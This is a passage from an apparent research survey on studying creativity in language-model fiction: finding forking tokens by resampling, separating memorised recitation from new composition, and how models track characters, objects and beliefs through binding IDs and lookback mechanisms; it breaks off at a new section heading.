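Diversity is a property of a set of texts, so researchers can't measure it from a single forward pass. One pass gives the entropy of the next token, but this doesn't show whether the options lead to different stories or to the same story in different words. To estimate diversity, researchers have to sample texts from the model. Sampling sixteen 500-token stories takes 8,000 forward passes for one prompt and one intervention, whereas measuring a logit difference takes one.

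Researchers can make diversity practical to study by explaining one choice that accounts for much of it, then checking the result on complete texts. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 recent models, and 80.5% of them included a river. Researchers could have a model complete "Time is a" and measure the log-odds of "river" against all other words, before and after post-training. If ablating some component lowered those odds, they would sample full answers, count the distinct comparisons, and ask readers whether the new ones made sense. The readers' judgments matter because an ablation that merely damaged the model could also make "river" less likely.

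## Places where the text could go several ways

Comparing many samples from one prompt shows how much a model's stories differ, but not where they diverge. If a few words account for most of the difference, researchers could study those words instead of whole stories, since a single word has a position and a logit difference. The obvious candidates are the tokens where the model's next-token distribution has the highest entropy.

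### Forking tokens in mathematics

The idea comes from research on mathematical reasoning. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B work through problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and computed the entropy at more than a million tokens. Entropy was below 0.01 at about half of them, so the model was almost certain what to write next. The researchers called tokens above the 80th percentile, 0.672, forking tokens. Words with high average entropy included "however", "wait" and "suppose", which often begin a new step. Tokens with low average entropy were mostly word endings and pieces of formulas or code.

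To test whether forking tokens matter, one experiment changed the sampling temperature separately at these tokens and at all the others. Lowering the temperature at forking tokens reduced accuracy more than lowering it at the others. Raising it at forking tokens gave much better results than raising it at the other tokens, which could make the model write nonsense.

These tests treat a fifth of all tokens as a single group, so they don't show that any particular token changes the solution. They also provide no direct evidence about fiction, which has no right answer to count. The percentile is also a problem because, by definition, a fifth of the tokens in any text lie above its 80th percentile. The same rule would label about 80 tokens as forks in a 400-token story even if nothing depended on any of them.

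Keeping the 0.672 threshold instead of the percentile doesn't solve this, because entropy varies by genre. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) estimated entropy with language models and found the lowest values in children's stories, higher values in other fiction and the highest in modern poetry. With a fixed threshold, a modern poem would therefore tend to have more forks than a children's story, regardless of the role the words played in each.

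### An uncertain word may change nothing

Suppose a model is writing about a woman with a visitor at her door. After "The house was", it gives "quiet", "silent", "still" and "hushed" a probability of 25% each. The entropy is 2 bits, but the story will probably be much the same whichever word comes next. Later, after "She turned the key and the door", it gives "opened" 90% and "locked" 10%. The entropy is about 0.47 bits, but whether the visitor can walk in depends on this word.

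Wang and colleagues' entropy threshold of 0.672 would select the synonyms but not the door. They don't state the base of their logarithm, but if it is the natural one, as in most software, the threshold is about 0.97 bits. A choice between two words has at most 1 bit of entropy, so it would exceed the threshold only if the split were between about 40/60 and 50/50.

To measure a word's consequence, researchers have to look at what follows it. For example, after "opened" the visitor might come in through the door in 70% of continuations, go away in 20% and break a window in 10%, while after "locked" the shares might be 10%, 60% and 30%. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the synonyms it would be close to 0.

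Entropy does limit one kind of consequence. The mutual information between a word and the outcome is how much knowing the word reduces uncertainty about the outcome, and it can't exceed the word's entropy.

In the example, the outcome has an entropy of 1.27 bits over all continuations and an average of 1.17 bits once the word is fixed, so the mutual information is only 0.10 bits. Switching the word changes the story a great deal, but the model writes "locked" too rarely for the choice to explain much of the variety in its stories. A study of variety should rank tokens by mutual information, but the distance is the better measure for finding a strong contrast for patching.

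Many high-entropy tokens are function words. In *More Bang for the Buck* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a system for checking mathematical solutions branched wherever entropy exceeded a threshold, mostly at words like "then", "if", "thus" and "so". Cao and colleagues take this as evidence that such tokens are structural pivots. However, they ranked words by how often each occurred at a branch point. Words like "then" and "if" are common everywhere, so the ranking alone doesn't show that they are especially likely to be branch points. Cao and colleagues also say that creative writing needs further investigation. In a story, "but" may introduce a reversal or merely vary the rhythm.

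Some uncertain tokens have little to do with meaning. *TreeAdv* (2026) describes a training method that branches at high-entropy tokens, except those on a list of formatting tokens such as whitespace and brackets.

*A Tale of Two Temperatures* (Olausson, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) defines a fork as a position whose token sharply limits what the finished text can mean. The paper's example is a line of code that imports one of two libraries, after which the rest of the program has to use that library. This definition suits fiction better than one based on entropy, but it takes more work to apply.

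### Finding forks by resampling

The method for measuring such effects is older than Wang and colleagues' threshold. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) first had GPT-3.5 write an answer by always taking the most probable token. At every position in that answer, they then listed up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5% and had the model finish the text 30 times from each. They used a second model to extract the final answers, which gave a distribution over answers at every position, and a statistical model to look for abrupt shifts in these distributions.

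One question required the name of an actress. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia". After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. Other shifts occurred at tokens as minor as an opening bracket.

Bigelow and colleagues found almost no correlation between how likely a token was to be a fork and the probability the model had given it. Many of the clearest forks were tokens the model had given a high probability. Bigelow and colleagues didn't test entropy, but it is usually low where one token has a very high probability, so an entropy threshold would probably have missed many of these forks.

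In one of their seven tasks, GPT-3.5 had to write a five-sentence story that began with a given sentence and ended with one of two others. Only 7% of the 30 stories had an abrupt shift in the odds of the two endings, compared with 27 to 63% of the texts in five of the six other tasks. More often, the odds drifted gradually. This counts against the idea that a few tokens settle a story, although stories without prescribed endings may behave differently.

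A second analysis gives a different impression. It estimates the chance that ordinary sampling would get through the whole text without choosing an alternative that greatly changes the outcome. If *h* is the chance of choosing such an alternative at one token, then

survival = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

(The formula printed in the paper would give a curve that rises along the text, but the paper's plotted curves fall, as this one does.) Survival averaged 0.27 for the stories, similar to the reasoning tasks. With two endings, a change counted only if it shifted the probability of each ending by more than about 42 percentage points. A 1.3% risk at each of 100 tokens brings survival down to 0.27.

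The two results are compatible because the search for abrupt shifts covers only the text the model wrote, while survival also covers words it might have written. In these stories, the model's text rarely settled the ending abruptly, but at many points a less likely word could have changed it.

### What researchers know about fiction

Little published work seems to examine token entropy in stories, and none of it appears to trace what happens inside a model when a story could go several ways. *Lost in Stories* (2026) measured entropy in long generated stories and found it was higher around passages that contradicted earlier ones. A high-entropy token in fiction may therefore be a place where the model has failed to keep the plot consistent.

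Other studies measure how open the next event is. In *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025), people retold stories such as Cinderella, and after each utterance a model wrote 50 possible next events. *DraMaze* (2026), a study of serial drama scripts, sampled 32 possible next events at each checkpoint and grouped them by the device that moves the plot forward. In five scripts, the entropy over these groups generally fell after episode 20. Grouping events keeps synonyms from counting as different options, but it doesn't identify the word that ruled an event out.

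### A procedure for a 300-word passage

A 300-word passage has about 400 tokens. It should come from an open model because the later steps need activations. Researchers should sample it at temperature 1 without discarding any tokens.

One forward pass over the passage gives the entropy and the alternatives at every position. The entropy calculation needs the whole vocabulary. *TreeAdv* used only the 20 most probable tokens, which makes entropy look lower than it is. If 10% of the probability falls evenly on 100 other tokens, the estimate is about 1 bit too low.

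Researchers should then keep every position where some alternative has a probability of at least 5%, apart from formatting, and not only the positions with the highest entropy. If this leaves 150 positions with three options each, including the word in the passage, the model writes ten 250-token continuations from each of the 450 options. The continuations are all the same length so that a late word has as much room to affect the text as an early one.

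The next step is to code each continuation by recording what happens in it. Events, tone and viewpoint need separate codes, because a word can make a scene more menacing without changing what happens. Comparing the shares of each outcome then gives the distance between the original word and each alternative. Bigelow and colleagues weighted continuations by their probability, but a simple count is better here, because probable continuations already turn up more often in the sample.

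Ten continuations are enough only for a first screening. For an outcome that occurs half the time, two sets of ten from the same prompt differ by chance alone by about 18 percentage points on average. Bigelow and colleagues found that 10 to 20 samples worked nearly as well as 30, but they were counting shifts along a whole text, a count that combines evidence from many tokens.

The ten most promising positions therefore need a second round, with 100 new continuations each for the original word and its strongest alternative. With that many samples, differences due to chance average about 6 points. The samples must be new because the largest of several hundred noisy differences are partly due to luck.

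| Stage | Options | Continuations per option | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 450 | 10 | 1,125,000 |
| Confirmation | 20 | 100 | 500,000 |
| Total | | | 1,625,000 |

Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens per text and paid about $2 per million for GPT-3.5 in 2024. At that price, the passage would cost about $3.25, plus a small amount for a cheaper model to code the outcomes. On a local machine that generates 2,000 tokens per second, it would take about 14 minutes. Checking the codes takes longer. If two people check the same 200 continuations and each spends a minute on every one, they need almost seven hours in total.

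The study also needs a baseline. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compared continuing a model's reasoning from some point with starting again from scratch on the same budget. Only 1 of 178 cases had a point in the reasoning whose value a fresh start couldn't match. The equivalent for a story is to sample 100 passages from the original prompt. If the visitor comes in through the door in 65% of those passages and in 70% of continuations after "opened", that word shows little effect.

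### Where the procedure can go wrong

Coding the outcomes requires the judgement that the method was supposed to avoid. Bigelow and colleagues found that even factual answers sometimes counted as different outcomes when they differed only in wording. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar measure of forking with 20 continuations per position and a single model as judge, and acknowledges that this makes the result noisier. A judge that treats "tense" and "menacing" as different tones can count a pair of synonyms as a fork. Yes-or-no questions fixed in advance, such as "Is the visitor inside by the end?", reduce the risk, but tone will remain harder to code reliably than events.

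A test that changes one word can also understate how strongly the model tends toward an event. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that when researchers remove an idea from a model's reasoning, the model often brings it back later. A model forced to write that the door "opened" might likewise write in the next sentence that the woman slams and locks it. The distance at "opened" would then be small even though the lock is central to the plot. Researchers should record whether the original event returns and how many times they have to remove it before it stays out.

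Some choices have no single decisive token. A narrator may become unreliable through several slightly odd phrases, none of which would matter alone. *Thought Anchors* (2025) resamples reasoning one sentence at a time, with 100 continuations for each sentence, and the same approach works for prose. At that rate, a passage with 20 sentences would need about 500,000 tokens. *Thought Anchors* compares outcomes using KL divergence, which becomes infinite if an outcome appears in one set of samples and never in the other. Total variation is therefore safer for small samples.

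The sampling settings also change which forks exist. At a temperature of 0.7, the probability of "locked" falls from 10% to about 4%, below the 5% cut-off. At 1.5, it rises to about 19%. Top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens until their total reaches *p*, removes "locked" at p = 0.9 because "opened" alone reaches 90%.

Post-trained models have fewer plausible ways to continue a text. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured this with the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy, which estimates how many plausible next tokens the model has at each step. On story prompts, it fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning and to 2.17 after preference training. Yang and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.9, so their figures leave out unlikely words like "locked", even when those words would greatly change the story.

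They also found that the branching factor usually falls as a text gets longer, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. A decline towards the end of a story is therefore not evidence that the plot is closing in on its ending.

Resampling can find only options the model is likely to take. *Echoes in AI* (2025) had GPT-4 continue the opening of Kafka's "Give It Up!" 100 times. In Kafka's ending, a policeman tells the lost narrator to give up and turns away. None of the continuations resembled this ending, though many shared plot elements with each other. Researchers studying a literary passage can add the author's own word to the list of alternatives, however improbable it is, and see whether the model's continuation builds on it.

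### Explaining a fork

Once researchers have confirmed a fork, they can use the logit difference between its two words as the metric in a mechanistic study. They also need a contrast pair. For the door, an earlier sentence could say "She had come to let him in" in one version and "She had come to keep him out" in the other. If the model favours "opened" more strongly in the first version, patching between the two can identify the components through which the woman's intention affects the choice of verb. To find out whether the same components also affect the plot, researchers have to intervene on them, let the model finish the passage and code the outcomes again.

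Researchers could also test whether the model represents the outcome before it writes the deciding word, as some models do with a rhyme. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) studied this in mathematical reasoning. They resampled to estimate the distribution of final answers, trained linear probes to predict that distribution from activations, and steered the model with differences between average activations. Steering was easier at tokens where the model was more uncertain.

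Part of that correlation may come from arithmetic, because the same change in a logit changes a probability more when the probability is split among several tokens. A study of stories should therefore also report the change in logits.

A successful probe would save money by predicting forks without resampling, but it wouldn't show that the model had considered both versions of the story. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that activations can reveal unchosen paths for several reasons. The model may have worked out where each path leads, or it may have encoded facts about the situation from which the probe learned to reconstruct the paths. For example, an activation that encodes a locked door and a visitor outside contains much of what a probe needs to predict a broken window.

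Researchers can study a fork by steering the model's activations there. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a direction in activation space that represents how common each word is. In three mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct left out part of the question after writing a comma, a full stop or "The". When the direction was weakened, the model chose a less common word it had ranked second or third, and then reached the right answer. The paper presents these cases as illustrations and doesn't claim to show that the single token caused the change. In a story, researchers could weaken the same direction at one fork and resample to see whether the less common word leads to different events or only to different wording.

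## Separating recalled text from new composition

Every target so far is based on the assumption that the model composed the text under study. The model may have recited it instead, and any claim about creativity has to rule that out first. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and got back a near-perfect copy of the whole book. A researcher who traced that output would find components that retrieve stored text, and might mistakenly report that they produce suspense or comic dialogue. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues point out that a paragraph copied from the training data will be coherent, but only because the model has learned to copy.

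### Degrees of copying

Suppose that the training data contain the line "The fox came down the hill at night". A model's output can be closer to it or further from it:

| Output | Relation to the training line |
|---|---|
| The fox came down the hill at night | verbatim recall |
| The fox crept down the hill at night | near copy |
| The owl came over the barn at dusk | reused template |
| By dusk the hens had gone quiet | new composition |

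An exact search finds only verbatim recall. To catch near copies, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) counts the tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the original. It treats an output as recited if that number is at most a quarter of the output's length. The near copy above would count as recited because it changes one word in eight, while the template changes four and would not.

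Detecting templates requires comparing structure. McCoy and colleagues parsed the output of several early models and found that 74% of Transformer-XL's sentences had a syntactic structure that no training sentence had. But a parser can't detect a borrowed plot, so calling a text new composition means only that nobody has found its source.

### Counting unseen phrases

The simplest score for n-gram novelty is the share of a text's n-grams, or sequences of *n* words or tokens, that don't occur in the reference corpus. Take a corpus of two lines, "The fox came down the hill at night" and "The owl came over the barn at dusk", and a model that writes "The owl came down the hill at dusk":

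| *n* | n-grams in the sentence | Unseen | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 ("owl came down", "hill at dusk") | 0.33 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |

The sentence has either no novelty or complete novelty, depending on *n*. With real training data, Padmakumar and colleagues used values of *n* from 4 to 6, because almost all shorter sequences had occurred before and very few longer ones had. The longest copied stretch, here the five words "came down the hill at", is more useful for detecting recall.

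Searching a real corpus is harder, because it may contain trillions of tokens. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there, much as a dictionary sorts words. All the places where "came down the hill" occurs are next to each other in the list. A program finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 41 steps for each in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. It then counts the entries from the first to the last, including both. Such a search takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The index needs 7 bytes per token, so indexing the 5 trillion tokens that *Infini-gram* covers takes about 35 terabytes.

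A corpus searched for matches can show what a model could have copied only if it is the model's own training data, which few developers publish. The choice of corpus may even reverse a result. An earlier study searched a general collection of web text and found that n-gram novelty fell after post-training, but Padmakumar and colleagues found that it rose. They suggest that the different corpora explain the disagreement.

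The choice of human text for comparison also matters. In their RAVEN tests, McCoy and colleagues used held-out text from the same source as the training data. Their models produced fewer new word pairs than people did but more new sequences of six words or longer, although GPT-2 occasionally copied passages of over 1,000 words. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, found the opposite pattern in Pythia-12B, an open model. About 93% of its ten-token sequences were new, compared with 98% in human text written after the training data was collected. Pythia looked more novel than people at every length when compared with held-out text, but a quarter of the held-out documents shared a 50-token sequence with the training data. Similar duplicates may have affected RAVEN, although Merrill and colleagues point to differences in scale to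 explain the conflicting results.

They also found that larger models and models sampled at low temperatures copied more. At a temperature of 0.5, only 71% of Pythia's ten-token sequences were new. Lowering the temperature to reduce noise in an experiment may therefore increase copying.

### Unseen phrases and expert judgement

A high score shows that the wording is absent from the training data. To test how well the score predicts creativity, Saakyan and colleagues took 50 passages of about 400 words from fiction in *The New Yorker*. Two OLMo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, each wrote their own versions of 25 of these passages from one-sentence summaries, imitating the original writers' styles. The researchers split all the passages into short expressions and selected about half of the expressions for rating, based on how many unseen n-grams each contained.

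Twenty-six professional writers then read the passages closely, with three writers assigned to each passage. They judged whether each selected expression made sense, fit its context and was novel, and it had to meet all three criteria to count as creative. The study collected 8,618 annotations, including those from a small follow-up.

The novelty score in this study uses a variable *n*. For each word, the researchers looked for the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the training data and calculated how often the word follows that run. If "came down the hill" occurs 40 times and "at" follows it 10 times, "at" has a probability of 0.25. An expression's score is its perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of its words' probabilities. A two-word expression with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.01 has a perplexity of 1/√(0.25 × 0.01) = 20.

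Expressions with higher perplexity were more likely to be judged creative. An increase of one standard deviation in log perplexity multiplied the odds by 1.96, after allowing for differences between raters, passages and sources. Such an increase would raise a 5% chance of being judged creative to about 9%.

Creative expressions are rare, so the fact that only about 9% of expressions in the most novel quarter were judged creative is weaker evidence against the measure than it seems. The writers marked only 7% of the selected expressions as novel, and if 7% of all expressions were creative, even a perfect measure would reach only 28% in the top quarter. The creative expressions that the measure missed are stronger evidence against it. About a quarter of them had below-average perplexity, and 8% were in the lowest quarter of all expressions. One low-scoring example describes a pine bough that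 "lay across the roof of the house like the severed hand of a giant".

In the models' text, unusual wording also tended to fit its context less well. Among expressions that made sense on their own, an increase of one standard deviation in log perplexity lowered the odds of fitting the context by about 38% for the larger OLMo model and 16% for the smaller one. In human text it made no detectable difference. The larger model differed clearly from the human writers, but the confidence interval for the smaller model's difference from them includes zero. Steering a model towards rarer wording might therefore produce more phrases that don't fit their context.

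In the follow-up, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 each wrote five passages, and the odds of a writer judging an expression creative were about half as high for these passages as for human text. The researchers couldn't measure these models' n-gram novelty accurately because their training data are private. They also had GPT-5 mark novel expressions in pairs of passages that experts had already compared. The number of expressions it marked predicted the experts' preferences slightly better than an index based on unseen n-grams.

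### Testing whether a model has memorised a passage

A low novelty score doesn't prove recall. Many writers use the same common phrases, and a model may have trained on a passage without being able to reproduce it. Cooper and colleagues test for recall directly. They give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from a book, then multiply the probabilities it assigns to each of the next 50. This requires one forward pass and no sampling.

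Under one criterion, a 50-token passage counts as memorised if the product of its token probabilities is at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. Ordinary fiction falls far below this threshold. At 3 bits of surprisal per token, near the low end for published fiction, the product would be 2⁻¹⁵⁰.

The researchers moved this window through 200 books, ten characters at a time, and tested 14 open models. Most models had not memorised most of the books, even in part, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely. All 200 books came from a collection that several of the models had trained on, so a book's presence in the training data does not reliably predict whether a model can recite it.

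### Does recall use its own components?

If recall had its own components, researchers could switch them off and study what remained. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues looked for such components in GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024). They compared 442 paragraphs that the model continued exactly for 50 tokens with 12,422 that it didn't. Changing one distinctive word in the prompt could stop the model from reciting the text. In one case, replacing "email" reduced the exact match from 50 tokens to about 5, even though the word came about 20 tokens before the recited text began.

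Recitation involved many layers, but one attention head in an early layer stood out because it attended mainly to rare words. Vivid prose also tends to contain rare words, so a researcher comparing literary passages with plain rewrites could find the same head and wrongly conclude that it responds to good diction.

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, asked whether a model starts and continues a recitation of memorised text in the same way. They shortened prompts until the recitation failed, to find the token where the model's own continuation diverges from the memorised text. They then searched for the connections between components that mattered at that token. Disrupting 141 of these connections, 0.43% of the total, also stopped recitations already under way, reducing accuracy on the next memorised token from 97% to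 about 13%. The smallest sets of connections they found for continuing a recitation had much less effect on starting one.

Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small set of connections may trigger access to text stored throughout the model. The evidence is weak, because the researchers used activations from contrast pairs as replacements, and the connections no longer accounted for the behaviour when they used zeros or averages instead. Some pairs also involve an ordinary grammatical choice. In one, the model prefers "who" after the first text and a full stop after the second, so the connections may partly control how a sentence continues.

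Merullo and colleagues reduced recitation by editing a model's weights. They measured curvature, which is how sharply a model's errors increase when its weights move in a given direction, and averaged it over many texts. Average curvature is high for directions that many texts depend on and low for those that matter only to particular texts. The researchers removed low-curvature directions from the MLPs in three layers of OLMo-2 7B. Exact recitation of memorised training text fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, and of historical quotations from 99.9% to 16.1%.

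The edited model performed at 95 to 106% of its original level on logical reasoning, so recitation is at least partly separable from other abilities. But its performance fell to 66 to 74% of the original level on arithmetic and 74 to 86% on factual questions answered from memory. The benchmarks didn't measure the quality of fiction, which may also depend on remembered facts and phrases.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, found a similar result for attention heads. They switched off 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL, choosing ones that the model didn't need for predicting Wikipedia text. Recitation fell by 91.5%, while prediction of Wikipedia text improved slightly. Switching off the same number of heads at random also reduced recitation, but it ruined the model's predictions. Switching off a different set, chosen with another benchmark, reduced recitation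 too, which suggests that no single small group of heads is responsible. They didn't test text that was equally predictable but not memorised, so the heads may contribute to confident predictions in general.

Recitation of particular passages may depend on far fewer weights. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that setting a very small share of Pythia-1B's parameters to zero stopped it from reciting a sample of memorised sequences. The researchers chose parameters that had contributed to learning those same sequences, so the result doesn't show that these parameters store other texts. None of these studies identifies components that researchers could remove to leave only composition.

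### Crossing familiarity with quality

Researchers can instead control for recall in the design of a study. If they compare strong writing with weakened versions, they can use some passages that the model has memorised and others that it hasn't seen, and weaken both in the same way. Let each letter stand for a component's average effect in that group of texts:

| Source | Strong original | Weakened version |
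|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A | B |
| Unfamiliar | C | D |

Only group A contains text that the model can recite, because weakening a passage changes its wording. The difference A − B therefore combines quality and recall, while C − D reflects quality without recall. Subtracting one from the other estimates the contribution of recall:

recall = (A − B) − (C − D)

A study that uses only famous books measures A − B and can't separate the two. With all four groups, the results might follow one of these patterns:

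| A | B | C | D | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | the component responds to quality, or to something else that weakening changes |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | it helps to retrieve remembered wording |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | it responds to the book, author or subject, even in a rewrite |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | it responds to quality (0.2) and also contributes to recall (0.3) |
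| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | it responds to quality only when the model can't recite |

The third pattern is a particular risk with canonical works such as Melville's "Bartleby, the Scrivener", because a model may recognise the author even when the wording has changed. The last pattern would be the most interesting for a study of creativity, because it suggests that the model has a component it uses when composing but not when reciting.

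Researchers can fill the familiar groups by running the test that Cooper and colleagues used and keeping the passages that reach the threshold. For the unfamiliar groups, the safest choice is fiction published after the model's training data were collected. If the training corpus is open, researchers can also search it for sequences from older passages. Saakyan and colleagues checked that fifteen 15-word sequences from each passage had no matches, but they initially missed two passages that were in the training data because the search service was unstable.

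Recent fiction may differ from older books in vocabulary and subject, so the two sources should match in genre, length and, as far as possible, period. One way to match them is to take both from the same book, using passages that the model can recite and passages that it can't. However, the model may also have been trained on the passages it can't recite, and those it can recite may be famous ones that readers quote because they are better written.

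Researchers should check the effect of predictability separately from that of memorisation. In Pythia-2.8B, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found that the gap between the two highest logits averaged 8.8 on memorised text and 2.0 on other text. An intervention that narrows the gap by 3 would often change the next word in ordinary prose but rarely in a recitation. Researchers should therefore compare changes in both the logits and the words produced. They could also include new stories with a repeated refrain, which the model can easily predict from context without having memorised it.

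The estimate of recall is a difference between two differences, so it is noisier than either. If all four groups are the same size and vary equally, estimating recall as precisely as C − D requires twice as many passages per group.

When the model writes the text itself, researchers can give it some openings from memorised books and some newly written ones. They should search each output for long copied stretches and near copies before tracing which components produced it. If an ablation then makes the writing worse only where the model had been reproducing memorised text, it has probably disrupted retrieval.

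## Keeping track of characters and objects

Studies of entity tracking mostly avoid the problem of recall, because they use short stories that a program fills with randomly chosen names and objects. The model has to work out who holds what, who is where and who knows what. Here is a small example:

*Anna put the key in the drawer while Ben watched. Ben put the letter in the vase and left. Anna moved the key to the box.*

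Suppose a story has a letter in a vase and a key that someone moves from a drawer to a box while Ben is away. Ben didn't see the key move, so he should still expect to find it in the drawer. Answers about where each object is, and where Ben thinks the key is, are right or wrong, and each is a single word whose logit researchers can measure. These facts also matter in fiction, because if Ben comes back and goes straight to the box, and nothing explains how he knew, the story has a plot hole.

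### Binding identifiers

After the first two sentences, a model has to represent which object is in which place. Researchers call this binding. Representing the four words "key", "letter", "drawer" and "vase" is not enough, because the same words would appear in a story where the key was in the vase.

The account that later studies build on comes from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* They proposed that a model gives both members of a pair the same label, a binding ID, and adds it to their activations as a vector. If *b₁* is the label for places in the first pair and *b₂* the label for places in the second, then

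activation at "drawer" = drawer + b₁

activation at "vase" = vase + b₂

Researchers can estimate the difference between the two labels, though they can't observe either one alone. They average the activations of second places over many stories, then subtract the corresponding average for first places. The differences between particular places average out, leaving b₂ − b₁.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this in LLaMA-30B with texts saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city each person lives in. They added the difference between the two labels to the activation at "France" and subtracted it at "Thailand", so that each country carried the other's label. Accuracy, judged by the original text, fell from 99–100% to 0–3%. If the intervention had made the model choose between the two cities at random, accuracy would have fallen to about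 50%, so the model had switched the two people's cities. When they also swapped the labels on the names, each name matched its original country again and accuracy returned to 97–99%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The labels also work across subjects. In a version with three people, the researchers erased the labels and replaced them with ones estimated from a task about coloured shapes. Accuracy was 71%, compared with 88% for labels from the original task and 31% for random vectors. A story needs general-purpose labels because any object may turn up in any place. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model bound its facts differently.

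Binding IDs seem to record the order in which pairs appear, and this becomes unreliable when there are many of them. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed pairs of prompts to separate three ways of finding an answer:

| Prompt | Text | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
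| Counterfactual | Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They copied the activation at the last token of the counterfactual prompt into the original prompt. If that activation encodes "the second pair", the model should answer "jam". If it encodes "whatever goes with Ann", the model should answer "ale", and if it points directly to the word "pie", the model should answer "pie".

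With 20 pairs, order determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers. Many of the others came from nearby pairs, which suggests that the model represented position only roughly, and the rest came mostly from the other two mechanisms. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also put filler sentences, such as "this is a known fact", between the pairs. With 10,000 tokens of filler, about the length of a long short story, information about order nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first pair. A model may therefore be most likely to confuse characters who enter in the middle of a crowded story. However, the filler contained nothing to track, and real fiction has few sentences like that.

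### Retrieving what a character believes

To answer a question about Ben's belief, the model has to combine a character, an object and a place. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how Llama-3-70B-Instruct does this. In the paper's stories, two restaurant workers each fill an opaque container, and the model has to answer what one of them believes a container holds. Each main experiment used 80 cases that the model already answered correctly.

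In a story where Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, the model labels each character, container and drink as first or second, according to Prakash and colleagues. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the labels for Carla and the cup, which serve as an address. It stores the drink's own label, "second drink", next to them.

When a question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their labels reach the last token and serve as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the label "second drink". The model then uses that label as a new pointer to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The arrangement makes sense because the model processes the story before the question, when it has no information about which fact it will need.

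To test the last step, they used a counterfactual story with the order reversed and new drinks:

| Story | First sentence | Second sentence | What does Carla believe the cup contains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Bob fills a bottle with beer | Carla fills a cup with coffee | coffee |
| Counterfactual | Carla fills a cup with tea | Bob fills a bottle with water | tea |

They copied the last token's activation from the counterfactual run into the original run, one layer at a time. When they copied it after layer 56, the answer changed to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the activation contained the answer itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the answer consistently changed to "beer", which is wrong for both prompts. The activation at those layers must have encoded "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. An answer that neither run would give is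 unusually good evidence for a proposed mechanism, because damaging the model or simply copying an answer across would be unlikely to produce it.

The researchers then added sentences stating whether one character could see the other, which serve the same purpose as "while Ben watched". They patched activations from a story with a visible character into one where the character was hidden, and checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of a drink. Patching the visibility sentence alone worked from layer 10 to layer 23, and patching the question and answer alone worked after layer 31. At the layers in between, only patching both together worked. This suggests that the model connects the two parts of the text at those layers, again by matching a pointer to an address.

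These stories are simpler than Ben's situation. A worker either knows what a container holds or doesn't, whereas Ben has a belief that used to be true. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM, an existing collection of stories about belief, but their most detailed evidence comes from the restaurant stories.

### When the key moves

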